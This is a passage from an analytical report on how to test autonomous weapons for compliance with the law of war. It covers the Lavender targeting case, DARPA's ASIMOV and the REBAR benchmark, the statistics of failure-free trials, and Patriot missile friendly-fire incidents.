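The best-known pass mark for machine-made targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. One officer said that after the approval he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that it was a man's.

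The army disputed this account, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was free to attack, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. The army does not appear to have published the sample check, so outsiders can't confirm the figure. On either account people approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But a maker of autonomous weapons could easily use the same kind of check.

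If the report is accurate, the 90 per cent is the share of marked people whom the checkers thought Lavender had marked correctly. Unlike the classifier's 95 per cent in the launcher example, it already takes into account how rare militants are in the population, which makes it more useful. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were mistakes. A random sample of several hundred can estimate such a share to within three or four percentage points, so the sample's size wasn't its main weakness.

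The check had other limits. A link to Hamas doesn't make someone a lawful target, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration and employed people who did no fighting. If the checkers relied on the same phone records and intelligence files as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its errors and counted them as correct. Abraham's sources said the number of people marked rose and fell with the threshold for counting someone as a militant, and a figure measured at one threshold doesn't apply at a lower one. The figure could also become outdated, because a phone that belonged to a fighter during the check might belong to his cousin a month later.

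The sample could not show whether the strikes were proportionate. Abraham's sources said the army at first accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army said it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. Even a perfect score for identifying militants would not establish which account was true or whether the strikes were lawful.

### As good as a human

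Under a proposed standard called the Arkin test, after the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, a machine passes if it follows the law of war at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Arkin has argued that machines could eventually do better than humans, because they don't need to protect themselves and don't act out of fear or revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to hitting or kicking civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a talk at a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) agreed that better compliance was technically possible but worried that too few people were investing in the controls that would bring it about.

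The test is attractive in practice because judges could compare recordings of human and machine attacks without knowing which were which, and they might agree on which attack was more careful even if they couldn't agree on the legal threshold.

The result would depend heavily on which human is chosen, though. A drone crew with hours of video and a lawyer on the telephone will make fewer mistakes than a frightened infantryman. "The same situation" is also hard to define. A human crew might have followed the launcher for an hour before attacking, so a comparison that gives them only the munition's 40 seconds takes away their main advantage. There is little data on human performance to compare with, either. The survey from Iraq measured admitted misconduct, not the share of attacks that hit the wrong target.

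A weapon with a lower error rate can also do more harm overall. If the munition makes half as many mistakes per attack as a human crew but is cheap enough to make ten times as many attacks, it will make five times as many mistakes. The mistakes may also cluster. Human crews vary more in what fools them, whereas Sparrow and colleagues expect common-mode failures among machines with the same design and training.

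Lawyers disagree about whether the comparison with human crews is relevant. Boulanin and colleagues describe two views of the law of war. On the first, the law regulates effects, so a state may use any mixture of people and machines whose effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires human beings to make certain judgements, so someone who holds this view could accept that a machine had outperformed every human crew and still consider its use unlawful. The Arkin test works better as a minimum. A munition that does worse than a trained crew should clearly fail, but one that does better must still satisfy the law.

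### Error limits and panels of lawyers

An absolute limit requires no comparison with humans. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. This standard suits hard boundaries, such as the edge of the search area. For the choice of targets, the absence of violations is strong evidence of compliance only if the tests were difficult.

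Other limits allow a small rate of failure. Sparrow and colleagues note that for weapons containing explosives, analysts typically have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. They rely on analysis because trials can't practically demonstrate rates that low. An equivalent limit for unlawful attacks would need a unit, such as errors per vehicle or per flight. A limit of one wrong classification per thousand vehicles would still allow about one error on every flight by a munition that passes over a thousand vehicles in two hours. Whoever sets the limit would also have to decide whether hitting an empty lorry counts the same as hitting a full bus.

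Where no figure is available, testers can ask a panel of legal experts to watch each attack, with the information available at the time, and vote. The experts may well disagree. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experimental study by Daniel Statman and colleagues, found wide disagreement about proportionality among military and academic experts.

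Bruun and colleagues describe disagreements over broader questions as well as individual cases. Britain and the United States hold that people may exercise their judgement well before an attack if technology and circumstances allow, while others think the judgement must come reasonably close to the attack to remain valid. Some of the experts in Stockholm thought the present limits on relying on machines were technical, in which case better software could remove them, while others thought the limits were legal. Whoever picks the panel would therefore have a large influence on the pass mark.

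A test team could work around this by having the panel grade only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the salt flat and the market, and requiring the munition not to attack in the disputed ones. This would give testers a usable oracle for flagrant violations. It would also make the munition less effective, perhaps much less if launchers often park near houses. The munition would still have to recognise which cases are disputed.

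### ASIMOV

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding an attempt to quantify some of this. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the agency asks for ways to measure both how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it. It makes sense to measure both, because completing nine missions out of ten without a violation means much more in a crowded town than in an empty desert. DARPA modelled the approach on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a device is.

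DARPA planned to judge the benchmarks on three qualities over 24 months. Coverage here means the share of scenarios and weapons that a benchmark can evaluate. Repeatability is how much the score changes when the scenario changes slightly. Compactness is how few measurements are needed to preserve 90 per cent of the coverage. A benchmark could do well on all three and still be wrong about which weapons will comply with the law, because none involves comparing scores with conduct in real operations. The second phase may at least compare simulated sensor data with real data.

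In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work, and the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and RTX. One of them, the US software firm CoVar (2024), planned to represent scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts and derive "ethical challenge ratings" from them. Another, Saab, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to make scenarios harder step by step, as some computerised exams do. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

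Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". Another philosopher, whose team had applied unsuccessfully for funding, mocked the idea of paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would go on to make. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, gave a better reason for the spending, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether machines can capture ethics. Asaro's objection applies less to the parts of compliance that testers can observe, such as whether a drone marks a target with bystanders next to it.

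The most detailed public result so far is a benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) present in *REBAR*. They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV. But several of them work at Kitware, one of the seven contractors, or at Duality Robotics, whose simulator they used. Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

REBAR starts from the Pentagon's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down in stages into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each has a difficulty on a scale up to 100. For detecting vehicles, REBAR rates the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and uses the lowest rating as the difficulty. A flight at high altitude in light rain may therefore have a difficulty of only 20, because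 the rain is rated 20. The aim is to certify a drone for a level of difficulty only if every condition it faced was at least that hard.

For a trial, Diller and colleagues wrote a simple program that made a simulated quadcopter search for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 set-ups that differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test of effectiveness alone. But it often marked targets with civilians nearby, even in the easier set-ups, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Since the team wrote both the drone's program and the benchmark, the trial demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about any real weapon.

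REBAR's score can rise when a system fails a check, because the score is the lowest difficulty among the checks it passed. In a worked example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest check and scores 50. The failure shows up only in a second figure, called confidence, which is the share of checks passed and falls from 100 per cent to about 67. Anyone who looked at the score alone would prefer the worse run. Confidence also counts every check equally, so in a combined total a drone could make up for endangering bystanders by being good at spotting lorries. The team discovered the problem with bystanders because it reported that behaviour separately.

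REBAR's measure of ethical difficulty also depends largely on visibility. Its example of an easy scenario is an open field on a clear day, and its hard example is a cluttered scene in the rain. But a launcher in a hospital car park at noon is easy to see, and it is still hard to judge whether to attack it. Users can add factors to the difficulty tables, and the simulator can give the drone perfect information about its surroundings, which lets testers examine its reasoning separately from its perception. However, someone with expertise in both robotics and the mission has to write the tables, which Diller and colleagues admit takes a great deal of labour. They also list things that simulation can't measure, including whether a real kill switch works and how well the hardware resists enemy interference.

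CoVar won its $8 million contract in October 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), so a 24-month programme should be nearly over. DARPA's official summary, *ASIMOV*, lists no results. No contractor appears to have published scores for a weapon in service, or a comparison of its difficulty ratings with military lawyers' judgement.

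## How many tests would be enough

Suppose the lawyers have agreed on how to judge every attack the launcher-hunting munition might make, and the test range is perfectly realistic. The test team still has to decide how many flights it needs before it can tell a commander that wrongful attacks will be rare. It can't fly every possible mission, so it has to use the missions it has flown to infer how the munition will behave on others.

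### More situations than anyone can list

The earlier count of 9,600 combinations of vehicle, terrain, weather, camouflage and jamming covered only the munition's surroundings. Sparrow and colleagues describe a "state-space explosion", in which current inputs combine with the contents of the machine's memory, the context of the mission and the possible courses of action. If the munition detected a launcher driving behind a barn two minutes ago, it may respond differently to a lorry coming out than to one it had not detected before. Its behaviour may also change when its fuel is low or its rules of engagement have changed. An advanced system generates its own courses of action, so testers can't list them all in advance.

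Adding 100 memory states, 50 mission contexts and 20 courses of action turns the 9,600 combinations into 960 million. At one flight a minute, day and night, testing each combination once would take more than 1,800 years. The Department of Defense puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios for such a system at billions to trillions in its guidebook for autonomous systems.

Some parts of compliance are much simpler to test. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which act when a single sensor reading passes a threshold and which ordinary tests can cover well. Whether the munition stays inside its search area also depends on only a few quantities, mainly its estimated position and the possible error in that estimate. The choice of targets causes the explosion in the number of test cases.

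Testers can't try every situation an autonomous system might face, just as pollsters can't interview every voter. Pollsters can rely on a random sample because they know roughly who the voters are. According to Sparrow and colleagues, testers of autonomous systems probably won't know the distribution they should sample from, even when there is no adversary. For example, nobody knows how often a launcher will stop beside a bus in the next war, so a random sample of test flights has to be based on a guess about what that war will be like.

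### Between the tested points

Testing a few conditions and inferring the rest works for bridges and for most of what aircraft and guns do, but Parnas warned that it is unsafe for software, whose behavior can change abruptly. Physical systems can also change abruptly, as an aircraft can near the speed of sound, but engineers can use physics to predict the change.

The munition's recognition software is built by machine learning. Engineers show it labelled pictures instead of writing its rules, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers, possibly hundreds of millions of them, until its answers match the labels. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), there is usually no theory to predict where the performance of such software will break down. Failures can occur anywhere in the tested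 range and don't cluster at its edges, such as in thick fog or at extreme altitude. The munition might correctly identify a water tanker from 300 metres and from 500 metres, but mistake it for a launcher from 410 metres when a shadow falls across the cab.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, took Parnas's view of software in general. Learned software is also harder to test because testers may be unable to recreate the exact picture that caused a failure. The Department of Defense therefore advises testing average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test plans may be adequate for average performance, but finding the worst cases requires a deliberate search for failures.

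### The three-over-n rule

Random sampling doesn't depend on smoothness. If the team flies missions chosen at random from those the munition will fly in use, it can estimate an upper limit on how often wrongful attacks occur, even if it doesn't know what causes them.

Let p be the chance that a flight includes a wrongful attack. The chance that one flight is clean is 1 − p, and if the flights are independent, the chance that n flights in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean flights, the team asks how large p could be before such a run of luck became implausible. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent, which gives

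(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the limit on p is about 3/n.

| Rate of wrongful attacks to rule out | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

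Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. It means a munition with a rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the munition is safe. That chance also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

Weapons that meet the limit can also fail the test. If the limit is one wrongful attack in 1,000 flights, a munition that makes one in 2,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without one. A munition that makes one in 10,000 still fails about a quarter of the time. A team could decide in advance to tolerate one wrongful attack, but then it would need about 4,700 flights.

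The calculation depends on accurate marking and sound sampling. If the judges miss half of the wrongful attacks, a clean record supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. Flying the munition past the same ten lorries 300 times does not produce 3,000 independent trials.

### What weapon programmes can afford

At ten flights every day, 3,000 flights would take 300 days and 30,000 would take more than eight years. That may be possible for a small, cheap munition that lands after each trial, but it is far beyond the reach of expensive programmes. The Missile Defense Agency lists 112 intercept attempts over two decades. Even if all of them had involved the same weapon and succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.6 per cent.

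One wrongful attack in 1,000 flights is not a demanding standard, because an army that launched 10,000 such munitions in a campaign could expect ten. Analysts apply a limit of one in a million to catastrophic accidents with explosives. Showing that a munition met that limit would require three million flights without a wrongful attack.

Counting vehicles instead of flights would overstate the evidence. If the munition passes 1,000 vehicles on each mission, three flights provide 3,000 decisions, but many of those decisions share the same light, camera and stretch of road, so an error in one is likely to recur in others. The team could also run the recognition software on a million stored pictures overnight, which would provide useful evidence about recognition but would not test the memory, the fuel or the choice of when to dive.

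### Airliners and self-driving cars

Engineers in civil aviation met the same problem earlier, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that test budgets for these systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

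A target of one critical failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system meeting it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They argued that engineers who set numerical targets for the rest of a system should apply them to its software too, and that nobody had a way to show that complex software met targets this strict. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most critical class, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

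In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. This is the three-over-n rule applied to miles instead of flights. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only setting an upper limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

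In December 2025 Jones asked in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, and carmakers do sell that many cars. But customers would own most of the cars in so large a fleet, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it sold any. An army could also collect evidence from thousands of flights in war, but the wrongful attacks among them would be real. They would also be hard to count, because the only record left by a munition that has exploded is the data it transmitted.

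### Fixes and updates

Strigini, replying to Jones in the same discussion, pointed out that the car calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. In weapon programmes, both change constantly.

Suppose the munition flies 2,000 missions without error and then dives on a water tanker, so engineers retrain the recognition software with more pictures of tankers. Strictly speaking, the new version has flown no missions. Engineers who change one line of ordinary code can sometimes argue that the rest is unaffected, but retraining may alter the internal numbers throughout the model.

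Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure. Estimates from the 1980s debate on missile defence put the chance that a fix introduces a new error at 5 to 50 per cent. At the low end, if the new error causes a wrongful attack on one flight in 50, the fix adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the average risk per flight. This added risk of one in 1,000 is as much as 3,000 clean flights had ruled out. The team could rule out an error that causes a wrongful attack that often with about 150 more clean flights, but it would have to repeat them after every fix, and rarer errors would take more flights to rule out.

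Some engineers have tried to use reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and extrapolate the trend. Littlewood and Strigini found that such models often give accurate predictions when the target is modest, but that further testing brings diminishing returns. In one military command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364, so an almost twelvefold increase in testing improved reliability less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

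Butler and Finelli used results from an experimental program to estimate how many repairs it would need to reach their own reliability target. Over six repairs, its chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Models that extend such trends also generally assume that repairs succeed, and that assumption is riskiest when one bad repair could kill people.

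A system that keeps learning after troops receive it can change without a programmer's involvement. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, say that testers would need to retest such a system periodically and predict what it might become. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes test results for such a system as only a "snapshot". It also warns that a learning component that spends most of its time in common situations may forget its training for rare but important ones. For example, a munition that had circled over empty desert for months might get worse at noticing buses.

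### Ways to get by with fewer trials

A designed experiment changes several conditions at once, following a plan to learn as much as possible from each trial. Testing every combination would take 9,600 flights, but about 80 well-chosen flights could include every pair of conditions, such as every vehicle in every kind of weather. This greatly reduces the number of flights needed if failures depend on one or two conditions at a time. However, testers could easily miss a failure that requires a water tanker, low sun and one particular kind of jamming, because 80 flights can include at most a third of the 240 combinations of vehicle, weather and jamming. Designed experiments also rely on the system's behaviour changing smoothly between the tested points. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that these experiments tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

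Bayesian statistics lets a team count evidence it already has. If engineers judge that component tests and simulations are worth 2,000 clean flights, the team needs only about 1,000 more to reach the one-in-1,000 limit. That judgement then supplies two-thirds of the evidence, and results from an earlier version of the software or an easier desert may not deserve so much credit. Without any such credit, Bayesian methods give nearly the same answer as the three-over-n rule. If the team starts out regarding every possible failure rate as equally likely, then even after n clean flights the chance that the next n will all be clean is only about one in two.

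A team can search for the scenarios where behaviour changes instead of sampling at random. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes software that does this for uncrewed underwater vehicles at US naval test sites. In the simplest example, a vehicle has to reach a goal and then a recovery point, and only the position of one obstacle varies. The software simulates a batch of positions, predicts from the results where the outcome will change, and chooses the next batch near there. It ends up with pairs of almost identical scenarios, one where the vehicle succeeds and one where it fails. Mullins's team used the software to design tests in the water. Their simulations with it showed that small errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own position could greatly change when it decided to return home.

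This kind of search is a good way to find faults that a random sample would probably miss. But it runs in a simulator, so it can find only the boundaries that the simulator reproduces. It may also miss small, isolated pockets of failure, which are the kind that learned software produces. The number of failures it finds doesn't directly measure how often they would occur in use, because the search is designed to find them.

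Testers can also use simulation to repeat rare events as often as they need. Suppose a bus passes the launcher during the dive on one flight in 10,000. The team would need thousands of ordinary flights to see this even once, but it can put a bus into each of 1,000 simulated dives. If the munition fails to break off in 20 of them, or 2 per cent, the estimated risk from buses is 0.02 × 1/10,000, or two wrongful attacks per million flights. The weakest part of this estimate is the frequency of one in 10,000, which comes from outside the simulator. An enemy who parked launchers next to bus stops could raise it to one in ten, and the risk would then be one wrongful attack in 500 flights. The team must also have thought to include buses. The Department of Defense recommends varying simulated scenarios automatically, which can produce situations that no tester imagined, but experts still have to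 set the ranges.

Butler and Finelli's calculations give some support to fast simulation. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each one in a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target would take only 1.3 years of testing. This looks promising for attack decisions, which are rare, but each of the munition's decisions depends on a long series of camera images. One input is therefore a whole flight, and a person or program has to judge every result.

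Certifying a system one task at a time reduces the number of situations to test. The Department of Defense compares this to the way human operators earn qualifications in stages. A munition might first be certified to hunt launchers in open desert by day, and later in farmland. Each task still needs its own failure-free trials, so showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 on ten tasks could require 30,000 flights. The method also depends on commanders using the system only for certified tasks, and soldiers often find new uses for their weapons. The department gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles.

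### What the 2025 guidebooks recommend

The Department of Defense's two guidebooks recommend a process for gathering evidence but set no universal number of trials. According to the autonomy guidebook, tests that cover huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, while realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. It therefore advises teams to begin with large batches of cheap tests on separate parts, such as the target detector and its camera. Teams then set aside the conditions in which the software clearly succeeds or clearly fails, and use the realistic tests on the rest. If a realistic test contradicts the cheap ones, they correct the model and run the batch again. They add components and repeat the cycle until they are testing the whole system with its users.

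Concentrating a limited number of flights on doubtful conditions is sensible, but the AI guidebook warns that learned software can fail anywhere in its range. A condition that looks easy in simulation may contain one of those failures, and the team will have set it aside. These flights also aren't a random sample of missions, so the team can't put their results straight into the three-over-n rule. To find faults and also estimate a failure rate, the team would have to keep some flights for random missions, including routine ones.

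The last step is to combine the evidence into an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe and effective enough for a stated use. The department accepts weaker evidence about the main software if a run-time monitor, a simple component that watches the software in use, can overrule it. The department does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

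## Why results from a test range may not hold in war

The three-over-n rule assumes that test missions are a random sample of the missions the munition will fly in war, which is never quite true. A difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. It can make a sound test result misleading even if nobody has changed the weapon.

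Suppose the munition makes a wrongful attack in one of every 10,000 flights over open desert and one of every 100 near towns. If 99 per cent of the test flights are over desert and the rest are near towns, the average risk per flight is 0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100, or about one in 5,000. If the fighting moves and 40 per cent of flights are near towns, the risk with the same software becomes 0.6 × 1/10,000 + 0.4 × 1/100, or about one in 250, which is about twenty times higher.

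A team that knew both rates could redo this calculation for any mix of missions. The problem is worse when war involves conditions that no test included, such as a town full of burning lorries, because the team then has no rate to use for them.

### How war differs from a range

Terrain and weather are the easiest differences to deal with, because a team can take the munition to a forest or wait for a dust storm. Civilian activity is harder to reproduce because the public stays off test ranges. Testers have to stage it themselves, and they can only stage behaviour they have thought of. War also changes what civilians do. Families may flee at night without headlights, or load their belongings onto the sort of lorry that could carry a missile.

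A weapon in war won't be in the condition it was tested in. After a month in the field it may have a scratched lens, and jamming may have cut its radio link. Its crew may not have slept for two days, and unlike a test crew, they know that people may die. The weapon will also operate near friendly radars, jammers and other munitions, in numbers that few test teams can assemble. An enemy can cause many of these differences on purpose.

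Official inquiries have documented several such failures in Patriot, an American air defence system in service since the 1980s. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. The crew must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless the crew stops it.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was on duty nearby but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an arithmetic error in the battery's computer.

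When Patriot's radar picks up a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile will be next and looks only inside that small region, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from start-up. To convert the count into seconds, it used numbers with only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the result was wrong by about one part in a million. The error grew as the computer ran:

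| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

Normally such an error would mostly cancel out, because the software subtracts one time from another. But Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the program, so the two times no longer contained the same error.

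Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and ran for days, against missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. The only endurance test GAO mentions came after the war. An earlier one would have been easy, since engineers could have left the computer on for a day and then fed it a simulated Scud, without a range or an enemy. But they would have needed a reason to doubt that batteries would keep moving.

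Field data could have revealed the fault in time. Israeli crews recorded a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours, and the Patriot project office received their data on 11 February. Patriot lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, which, in proportion, would occur after 20 hours. Officials didn't work this out because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

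This was a failure of effectiveness, because the battery didn't fire when it should have. But a similar error could make the launcher-hunting munition break its orders. If its position estimate were off by 687 metres, it could violate a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a hospital without detecting any problem.

### The Tornado, March 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

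The RAF's inquiry, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributory causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew had poor information about the surrounding air traffic.

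The crew had followed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British account is more useful to a tester, because equipment faults are normal in war and a safe system has to cope with them. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) uses the accident to argue for studying interactions as well as failed parts. The transponder was broken, but the computer applied its criteria correctly and still misidentified the jet.

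Tests had already revealed much of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, adds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. Developers never fully fixed this, Hawley writes, and crew training did not cover it. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, yet it assumed they would catch the errors and never tested that assumption.

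A suitable test would have put an ordinary crew in the control station, flown a friendly aircraft towards it with the IFF switched off, and recorded whether the crew tried to fire. It would not have needed a live missile. The time allowed for the decision would matter. The RAF board says the real crew had about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

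### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) blames a safeguard that commanders introduced after the Tornado shootdown. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that officers could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired once it was ready. There was no ballistic missile where the computer had sent the interceptor, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

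Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary didn't explain what had fooled the operators.

The accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to fire, but the extra check failed in both. If one source of interference misled both batteries, their agreement was no more reliable than a single report. If Hawley is right about the order, the safeguard also created a new hazard, which a short rehearsal with the real headquarters crew might have exposed. Interference is harder to reproduce, because a range test with a single battery can't show what happens when several radars operate close together. The coalition had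 about 60 batteries in the war.

Patriot also met far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. The two losses of friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, but amounted to only about one loss for every 20,000 friendly flights. By the three-over-n rule, testers would need more than 60,000 flights without such a loss to rule out a rate that low, which is more than coalition aircraft flew in the whole war. Random trials were therefore impractical, and the test had to target known weaknesses such as silent transponders.

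The crews had prepared for a different mix of missiles and aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking other aircraft. Hawley writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, while Patriot operates lower, in much more crowded air.

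After the war the Army tested revised Patriot software, this time paying more attention to its crews. The test was realistic enough to reproduce the failures seen in Iraq. Hawley wrote in 2007 that similar friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, but that officials mostly ignored the human problems when they asked to release the software. Ten years later he reported that such incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script. More than a decade after the Tornado was shot down, DOT&E was still recommending a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the Patriot simulations.

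### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Defense Science Board proposed giving Patriot operators more control, but an earlier disaster shows that this isn't enough by itself. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

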